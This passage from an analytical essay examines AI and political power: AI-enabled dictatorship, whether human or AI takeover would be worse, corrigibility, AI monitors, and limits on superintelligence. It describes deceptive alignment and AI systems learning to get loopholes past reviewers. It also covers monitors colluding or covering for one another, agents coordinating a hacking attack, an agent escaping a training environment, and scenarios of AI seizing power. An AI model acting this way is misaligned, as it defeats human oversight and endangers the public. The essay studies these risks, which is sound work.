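The ancient writers were hostile to both Tiberius and Sejanus, and Tiberius may have wanted some of Sejanus's victims gone anyway. But if their account is broadly right, Tiberius recovered his power because Antonia could give him information that Sejanus didn't control, and because armed men would obey Macro instead of Sejanus. A dictator who had replaced his guards, messengers and officials with copies of one AI system would have no independent source of information and no other forces to call on. He would still have the right to dismiss the system, but he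 would need the system itself to carry out the dismissal.

Harari's comparison of dictatorships with democracies is too one-sided. In the agenda model of Ali and colleagues, a divided legislature can be easier to exploit than one person with a veto. But the legislators in that model know exactly what they are voting on, while Harari's dictator doesn't know what is true. Having many people in government helps most when they have different sources of information.

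### If the AI stays loyal

A loyal AI would make a dictator much harder to manipulate. Sejanus could rule through Tiberius because the emperor needed guards and messengers, and some of them had ambitions. A ruler with loyal AI systems in those jobs would have fewer ambitious people around him, and the systems could tell him what the rest were plotting.

If one person seized power with the help of AI and kept control of it, the AI would still make most of the decisions, since he couldn't run a country alone. But it would decide as he would want, and if he changed his mind, policy would change. Joint rule would then be a human dictatorship that used AI as a tool. As the systems improved, he would need fewer people, and *AI-enabled coups* notes that he could replace even those who had helped him seize power. The human part of the government might shrink from a group to one person without losing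 any control over the AI, which is the reverse of what the convergence claim predicts.

By Bales's measure, humanity as a whole would not be disenfranchised if a person seized power with the help of AI. But a citizen facing the ruler's automated police would not be any freer just because a human gave the orders.

Qureshi objects that such regimes tend to fall, as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union did. Hadshar answers that both had rivals. Other countries conquered Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union lost a long competition with states that were visibly doing better. A regime that controlled the whole world would have no rivals. If several regimes remained instead, they might use AI to enforce a permanent division of territory and resources, provided such binding agreements prove technically possible.

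Human dictators also die. A ruler could name an heir, but his AI systems would have to obey the heir even when the heir's orders contradicted the ruler's. If he had forbidden this because he distrusted his heirs or wanted his policies to last for ever, his death would leave the AI ruling alone, like the system that the rich vegetarian could no longer correct. A ruler who used AI to live indefinitely could avoid this, but his subjects would have no prospect of a successor.

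### Which takeover would be worse

If a joint government of one dictator and one AI can become rule by either one, it matters which would be worse. In Forethought's rough research note *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Davidson leans toward the view that human rule would be worse, although most people would probably prefer it to AI rule.

Davidson first compares an average AI system with a randomly chosen person. Selfishness and cruelty often helped people during human evolution, and sometimes still do. Developers, by contrast, reward AI systems for being kind and honest, and can watch them far more closely than any society watches its members. Davidson therefore expects the AI system to live up to human moral standards better than the person.

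But an average AI system would not have seized power, so a takeover suggests that the training of the system that did so at least partly failed. This matters more for AI than for humans because AI values could vary more widely. Most people like friendship, games and happiness, whereas an AI might want something with no value to anyone.

To see why the spread matters, suppose everyone's values are scored on a scale where higher is better, the scores follow a normal distribution, and only people who score below −2 would seize power.

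| | Humans | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0 | 1 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 1 | 3 |
| Share who would seize power | 2% | 16% |
| Average score of those who would | −2.4 | −3.6 |

AI systems are better on average in this example, but the ones that take over are worse.

Davidson then argues against drawing the line this way, because whether someone seizes power depends mainly on how much they respect the law and other people's freedom, and only partly on what they would do with the power. Developers might fail to make an AI accept human control and still succeed in making it care about people. Suppose the 2 per cent of each group with the least respect for law seize power. If the correlation between this respect and the rest of their values is only 0.1, those other values average −0.2 for the human rulers and 0.3 for the AI rulers. If the correlation is 0.5, the averages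 are −1.2 for the humans and −2.6 for the AIs. In this example the AI rulers are better only if the correlation is below about 0.2, and nobody knows what it would be for a future AI.

The risk of cruelty may be higher with human rulers than with AI. Davidson expects the kind of person who would seize a country to be self-obsessed, and quite possibly manipulative and callous too. Such a person might torture people out of revenge or for pleasure, which an AI with strange goals would have no reason to do. But many rulers are cruel because they fear losing power or want more wealth, and a ruler with total security and limitless wealth would have fewer such reasons.

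Readers on the forum LessWrong raised several objections to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. Hubinger accepts Davidson's view if aligning AI turns out to be easy, but not if it is hard. Training that mainly rewards kindness may produce kind systems, but training that rewards finishing tasks by whatever means the system finds is more likely to produce systems with bad values. Hubinger expected developers to use more of this second kind of training, and they have since done so. Davidson acknowledges the problem in a note and lists habits that such training might instil and that would be a poor basis for governing the universe, such as a strong dislike of running out of time.

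Another reader disputes Davidson's claim that AI systems will care about things humans can recognise. Networks trained by reward often learn a goal their trainers did not intend. A system meant to identify tumours learned to identify the rulers beside them in photographs. Researchers can usually work out what went wrong in simple cases, but this reader suspects that the unintended goals of more complex systems will be harder to describe in human terms.

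The same reader thinks an AI takeover much more likely to end in extinction, because almost no competent human wants everyone else dead. People want others alive to love, admire or fear them. A different participant replies that conquerors have spared people largely because they needed them, and that Hitler might have killed more than 95 per cent of humanity if he could have replaced anyone with an AI he liked better. The first reader answers that even this would differ greatly from extinction, since the survivors' descendants might one day build something better.

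That answer depends on whether such a regime could ever fall, and Hadshar's reasons for thinking the regime might last weaken the answer. Otherwise, the exchange gives some support to preferring a human ruler, because the worst outcomes of AI rule include human extinction. Someone who fears deliberate, endless suffering more than extinction could reasonably conclude the opposite. Davidson calls the note rough, and one reader who went through its arguments came away thinking that human takeover would be better on average.

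Davidson also counts competence in the AI's favour, since an AI capable of taking over would avoid the disastrous blunders that a human might make. But a human who took an AI's advice could avoid them too, so in a joint government the AI's competence would serve the human's aims. The result could be good or terrible, depending on whether the dictator wanted people to flourish or wanted revenge. Advice to keep a human in charge is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which human and who could remove them.

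### Whether one takeover prevents the other

If human takeover is much less bad than AI takeover, it might seem worth encouraging. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* makes this argument. Suppose an AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future and a human takeover would destroy a tenth of it. If a human takeover would also end the race to build AI, and with it the danger of an AI takeover, it would be an improvement whenever the chance of AI takeover was otherwise above 10 per cent.

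Finnveden's argument undermines this one. In 30 of 100 hypothetical futures, AI is disloyal and will eventually take over. In the other 70, it is loyal and all goes well. Someone attempts a coup in 20 of the 100 futures, 6 with disloyal AI and 14 with loyal AI. In the table, a future that goes well has a value of 1.

| | If a coup always puts the human in power | If a disloyal AI takes over anyway |
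|---|---|---|
| 6 coups with disloyal AI | Gain of 5.4 | No change |
| 14 coups with loyal AI | Loss of 1.4 | Loss of 1.4 |
| Total effect of the coups | Gain of 4 | Loss of 1.4 |

In the last column, human takeovers happen only where AI would have been safe anyway, so they prevent no AI takeovers. The truth may be somewhere between the columns, because some coups might succeed using AI that was loyal at the time and would have become dangerous only if the race had continued.

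The two dangers also call for many of the same precautions. Davidson and his two coauthors recommend audits for hidden loyalties, monitoring of what AI systems do, and security that stops insiders from tampering with training. These would obstruct both a disloyal AI and a person like Reeves. But Hadshar warns that a precaution can move power from one group to another. A well-meaning company might secretly build its systems to shut down if a president used them to seize power. An audit that found and removed this hidden instruction would protect the public from the company, but the president's AI army would then obey an order to seize power.

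## What could keep humans in control of a joint government

An AI army that obeys every order cannot rebel, but it leaves citizens with no protection from whoever gives the orders. Obedience still matters to a joint government because most proposals for keeping humans in control assume someone can correct or remove the AI systems.

### AI that accepts correction and removal

If the council decided to replace its drafting system with a competitor's, a corrigible system would hand over its files and let the council switch it off, even though it could pursue its current goals better by staying on. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, takes this idea of corrigibility from Soares and colleagues and compares it to a constitutional limit, since people could narrow or end the AI's mandate.

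Nobody knows whether developers can build this disposition into a system capable enough to resist. A system might also learn to behave well during testing and pursue other goals afterwards, which researchers call deceptive alignment. If it did, a hundred successful practice shutdowns would be weak evidence that a real one would work. Rost notes some progress, in that weaker supervisors can partly oversee stronger models and researchers can pick out individual features inside commercial models, though they can't yet explain whole decisions this way.

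Even a perfectly corrigible AI needs someone able to correct it. Rost proposes that identifiable human institutions have the authority to override or dissolve the arrangement, and that using it never require abilities they lack. A council may have the formal authority but lack the abilities. If only the drafting system understands the software that pays the country's pensions, the council would have to ask the system to organise its own removal and trust it to do so honestly.

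The council must also be able to tell when removal is necessary. Few legislators could set interest rates, but they can see whether prices are rising, question the head of the central bank and change the law. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority can be legitimate if people do better by following it than by using their own judgement. They can assess this from its record without understanding its reasoning. But if one AI system both drafts the laws and compiles the statistics on how well they worked, the council would be judging the system by its own account. A statistics office with its own staff and surveys may therefore protect the council as much as an off switch does.

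The off switch also gives power to whoever controls it. Rost cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's warning that emergency powers tend to expand and become normal. A minister who could shut down the pension system "for safety" could threaten to do it during an election.

### AIs that check one another

Humans can't read everything an AI system produces, so developers already use AI to watch AI. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the typical arrangement, in which one advanced agent reviews another's actions and written reasoning about its plans, and tries to stop the other agent before it does harm. A council could do the same by having systems from three other companies inspect each draft.

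If each of the three systems misses one harmful draft in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one harmful draft in 1,000 gets past all of them. If they all miss the same drafts, one in ten gets through. Systems that learned from similar data are likely to miss some of the same drafts, and systems with the same hidden loyalty could deliberately cover for one another.

AI agents may also start cooperating without anyone telling them to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents used an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate the attack. They weren't monitoring one another, so the incident doesn't prove that a monitor would side with the system it watches. But separate agents did work together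 against their developer's wishes, and a government that relied on AI systems to check one another would have to assume that its own systems wouldn't do the same.

Monitoring is also getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on the institute's pre-release tests of advanced models. The researchers track the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent, and in December they reported that many of these were weakening, some faster than they had expected. Monitoring can still work while this happens, but a council would have to retest its monitors with each new model, and might at some point have to refuse an upgrade because nobody could monitor the new model well enough.

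### Trade and alliances

AI systems might leave humans some power even if they didn't care about humans at all. Bales points out that force isn't always the best way to benefit from others' work. Even the winner of a war loses resources, and an attacker can't be sure of winning. Humans would fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled, and if several powerful systems were competing, humans could ally with some of them against the others.

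For example, an AI system might gain 60 units by trading with a country, or try to seize 100 by force and lose 50 if it fails. With a 90 per cent chance of success, force is worth 85 on average, so the system attacks. If the country finds an AI ally that lowers the chance to 70 per cent, force is worth 55, and the system does better by trading. The humans and their ally can therefore deter an attack even if they would probably lose, as long as they make attacking worth less on average than trading.

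Trade and alliances may not work well together, however. Bales cites research by Martin and colleagues, which found that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely. But trade with many partners can make war more likely, because each country then depends less on peace with any one of them. Bales suggests that trade might therefore keep the peace best in a world with a single advanced AI. In that world, though, humans would have no second AI to ally with.

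Both protections also depend on how capable the AI systems are. Weak systems couldn't gain power over people, and Bales thinks extremely capable ones might not seek it, since they would have little use for human labour and human anger would pose little threat to them. The incentive to control people would be strongest somewhere in between, in what Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. Some systems might pass through this zone and then leave humans alone. But a system that needs nothing from humans has no reason to trade with them, and one less reason to avoid harming them as it remakes the world.

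Humans can also lose power through peaceful trade. Bales mentions critics who see China's Belt and Road lending and the US-backed Bretton Woods institutions as ways to wield power over other countries. A council that bought all its electricity from one AI-run company could come under similar pressure without any threat of violence. Humans who helped one AI system defeat another might also end up ruled by the winner, as the Tlaxcalans came under Spanish rule after helping Cortés defeat the Aztecs.

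### Powers that stay with humans

A constitution could require a human decision before the country goes to war, changes its voting rules or gives an AI system new powers. As the agenda-setter model shows, the right to refuse gives humans little control if refusing would have terrible consequences. The council therefore needs its own drafting office and engineers who can run the electricity grid without the AI. Both would look like a waste of money in years when the AI worked well.

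The council could also make every power it gives the AI expire after four years. The AI would then have to persuade the council to renew each power, and if the council did nothing or couldn't agree, the work would return to humans. This helps only if there are humans who can do the work. Otherwise, letting the powers expire would shut down the service, so the council would renew them every time.

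Keeping the list of reserved powers from shrinking is hard. Rost draws on the principle of subsidiarity, under which the lowest level of government that can do a job effectively should do it. An AI authority would receive only the jobs that human institutions had demonstrably failed at, within limits that courts could enforce. But if the AI does everything better, this reasoning supports giving it one job after another. Rost finds some resistance to this in the other half of the principle, which holds that communities have reason to govern themselves even when somebody else would do it more efficiently. People who want to keep a power on the list will need to defend it on those grounds, because humans may stop being better at exercising it.

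The United States and China have both endorsed human control, in different terms. After President Trump met President Xi in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's broader account called on both countries to keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). No written statement released after the talks included the military agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

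A promise to keep humans "involved" in targeting decisions could cover both an officer who has ten seconds to approve a target and a general who set the targeting rules a month earlier. It doesn't specify how much these people must know or what they must be able to stop. Still, if two governments make this vague promise, each can cite it when the other automates a weapon.

### The dispute of November 2026

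AI companies have argued in public about which decisions people should keep. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once this is safe. According to Mills, they reason that refusing becomes irrational or even unethical if AI can prevent disasters and cure diseases better than any person. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should use if the cars prove safer than human drivers.

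Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei had told the New York Times in February that society would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI, but he had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said people should have agency over the future. Neither Wang nor Altman named Anthropic. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

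Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted humans to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). He thought Mills had confused AI governing society with AI completing a task from start to finish, such as designing a drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control for commercial and political advantage while building the same kinds of products. Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Amodei didn't address his earlier remarks.

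Castro finds that Altman and Amodei hold more similar positions than their language suggests, since both say that people should remain in control and both sell systems that do more and more of the work. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but it is harder to apply to large tasks. A passenger in a self-driving car still chooses the destination, but an AI system told to keep a pension fund solvent may have to choose between raising contributions and cutting widows' pensions, which is a political decision. To keep such a task from becoming government, someone has to notice the political choice and send it to the council.

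Some people in the AI industry doubt that humans will stay in control. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes a "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the main force in society (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He said people hold this view because it seems inevitable to them, even if they don't think it good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes someone at a large AI company who expects an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule everyone permanently. He doesn't prefer this outcome but fears extinction more. These are impressions and conversations rather than a survey. But if the people who build AI systems believe human control is doomed, they have little reason to spend years designing ways to preserve it.

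### Review without feedback

When reviewers explain why they rejected a draft, they also teach the AI system which flaws they notice. Suppose a council's reviewers catch 80 per cent of false cost estimates but only 20 per cent of legal loopholes. If 50 drafts each contain a false estimate and another 50 each contain a loophole, the reviewers catch 50 of the 100 flaws. But a system whose training rewards approval may come to produce fewer false estimates and more loopholes, even without setting out to deceive the reviewers. If all 100 flaws are loopholes, the reviewers catch only 20.

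To prevent this, a government could let information flow only one way while a decision is open. The AI systems would submit their work for humans to review, but wouldn't see or adapt to the reviewers' responses. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) offers a mathematical argument for this structure. It examines when a group of humans and AI systems can divide responsibility for an outcome among its members under four conditions. Only members whose actions affected the outcome may bear responsibility. No member's share may exceed the probability with which they could have foreseen the outcome. At least one member must bear more than a trivial share. The shares must add up to 100 per cent.

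Problems arise when humans and AI systems form a loop. For example, a councillor comments on a draft, one system revises it, a second system forecasts its effects, and the councillor reads the forecast and comments again. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure each system's autonomy by multiplying the share of its actions that its human supervisor would not approve by the share of its beliefs that are independent of the supervisor's. If these shares are 0.9 and 0.8, the system's autonomy is 0.72.

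Let Λ be the autonomy of the least autonomous AI system in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member can foresee the loop's joint results with a probability above 1 − Λ, because the AI systems act partly on beliefs that nobody else can see. In a loop of n members, the shares of responsibility can then add up to at most n(1 − Λ), which is less than 100 per cent whenever Λ is greater than 1 − 1/n. They call this threshold the Accountability Horizon, and for a loop of three it is about 0.67. The table uses their examples.

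| Loop of three members | Λ | Most that each can bear | Most that all three can bear | Responsibility left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital with AI diagnosis and treatment advice | 0.175 | 82.5% | 247.5% | None |
| Financial trading | 0.621 | 37.9% | 113.7% | None |
| Trading with more autonomous systems | 0.70 | 30% | 90% | 10% |
| Trading with almost fully autonomous systems | 0.94 | 6% | 18% | 82% |

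Above the threshold, more audits and oversight boards don't help unless they make the AI systems less autonomous. The organisation could name one official to take the blame for everything, but this would break the rule that nobody answers for what they couldn't foresee. It could also leave some of the responsibility unassigned.

Tibebu and Shemtaga also describe a government of 20 elected officials and staff with four AI systems that draft policy, summarise public comments, analyse the effects of regulations and handle letters from constituents. The officials review everything the systems produce, and nothing the officials do goes back to the systems during the same round of decisions. Because there is no loop, the impossibility doesn't arise, however autonomous the systems are.

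The theorem assumes that each AI system behaves like a mixture of a policy that follows human wishes and a policy of its own, that members have some foresight of an outcome exactly when they have some effect on it, and that the feedback dies down so the loop settles into one stable result. The theorem also concerns individual responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the impossibility disappears if a group can be responsible as a whole, and courts sometimes hold several defendants jointly liable for a harm that nobody can divide between them. Their experiments with 3,000 computer-generated groups tested only whether the calculations match the theory. Nobody has yet measured the theorem's quantities in a real government.

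One step of Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof looks doubtful because it treats a limit on how much information each member has about the outcome as a limit on the probability with which the member can foresee it. If an outcome happens nine times out of ten, a councillor who knows nothing about the AI systems' reasoning can still foresee it with 90 per cent confidence, so the threshold may not apply to common outcomes. It is also odd that Λ depends on the least autonomous system, since one simple, closely supervised program could bring a loop of otherwise uncontrollable systems under the threshold.

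Even if the theorem is correct, an official can be responsible for a decision without making it. If she signs every draft unread, she is still part of a one-way structure, and her government can satisfy all four conditions while the AI decides everything. One-way review also makes it harder for her to get what she wants, because she can't explain what is wrong with a draft and get a better one before the decision. And if the developer later trains the system on her past approvals and rejections, the loop returns over several years.

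The one-way rule also seems to conflict with the best evidence that humans rule, which is that the AI system's drafts change when voters elect a different council. A government could keep both the rule and this evidence if the system adapted to the council's published goals but never learned which individual flaws the reviewers had caught or missed. The system would then follow changes in what people want without learning how to get flaws past the reviewers.

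### Safeguards that fail together

Rost applies six tests to a hypothetical superintelligent authority with a limited mandate: whether it is legitimate, whether it is accountable, whether people can correct it, whether it dominates them, whether its powers stay limited, and whether the arrangement can withstand stress. Rost finds structural failures on four, and thinks better institutions could repair two of them, by keeping its powers limited and helping the arrangement withstand stress. The other two seem to require new political theory. Citizens couldn't follow the reasons for the laws they live under, and they couldn't effectively contest the power of something permanently far more capable than they are.

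In existing governments, one check can fail while others work. If the auditors miss a corrupt contract, a journalist or a judge may still find it. Rost argues that this independence depends on the rulers and the ruled having roughly similar minds. If nobody can understand what a superintelligent system has done, the auditor, the journalist and the judge all fail for the same reason.

Limiting the difference in ability between humans and AI could therefore protect all the other safeguards. OpenAI proposed such limits on 30 November 2026 in *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, signed. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI companies would agree on how far superintelligence may exceed people and would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each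 threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. These omissions matter because companies compete. OpenAI reports that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that the pause put it at a disadvantage. A shared rule would remove that disadvantage only if rivals obeyed it. Perplexity may also be a poor measure of power. A thousand copies of a model working together have the same perplexity as one copy, but they could be much harder for a council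 to keep up with.

### Whether a loyal AI would still be a master

An AI system might pass every test of loyalty and still be able to take over if its loyalty ever changed. Bales reports the philosopher Robert Sparrow's argument that an AI with the power to rule us would be our master even if it were benevolent and never used that power, and that people should want to avoid such domination. Rost reaches the same conclusion from Pettit's theory.

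People who don't count unused power as a harm can reject this argument. To them, a loyal AI is no more a master than a strong neighbour who never hits anyone. Bales's example of an honourable basketball coach suggests another reply, that the AI's power might be legitimate. But players can leave the coach's team, whereas citizens may be unable to leave a country, or a world, that an AI runs.

AI systems might also limit their own power. Bales suggests that if some of them cared about people, they could build institutions that restrict what any of them can do to humans. For example, a system might need the agreement of six others and a human court to command the police. Sparrow could answer that the systems could still act together to abolish these institutions. Bales's proposal is stronger against this objection if humans control part of the mechanism, for example if the court can cut off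 the police force's communications.

A loyal AI might also differ from a kind master because its makers built it so that it can't want to interfere, whereas the master chooses every day not to. People have a form of control over such an AI if they can inspect it and repair it when it begins to change. Otherwise, they depend on its goodwill. It also matters whom the AI is loyal to. Pettit thinks citizens escape domination by the state only if they share control of it equally, so an AI completely loyal to one company would leave everyone else under that company's power.

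Some people propose making humans and AI systems so dependent on each other that neither can act alone. They argue that such a partnership is the only stable order that includes humans. A conflict with an AI enemy would end with one side winning, and competition would pressure the owners of an AI slave to give it more freedom. An isolated AI would be useless unless people acted on its advice, and then it would no longer be isolated. An AI god would eventually have no reason to keep humans. In a partnership, moving money or launching weapons might require approval from several human-supervised systems with different software, and AI systems might need continual human feedback to work at all. If this succeeded, it would also largely answer Sparrow, because an AI that can't function without people's cooperation isn't free to do as it likes with them.

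The argument is weakest where it rules out the AI god. Rule by an AI god may be bad for humans and still last, so the argument could show at most that partnership is the only stable order humans would want. That would be a reason to aim for partnership, but it wouldn't make partnership more likely. Supporters often compare the partnership to mitochondria, but Mohseni uses mitochondria as an example of a lasting partnership in which one side lost control. The AI's dependence on humans would also be partly artificial. Every required signature would slow the AI down, and a rival government that dropped the requirement would gain an advantage. The partners would therefore have to keep choosing not to drop it for as long as the partnership lasted.
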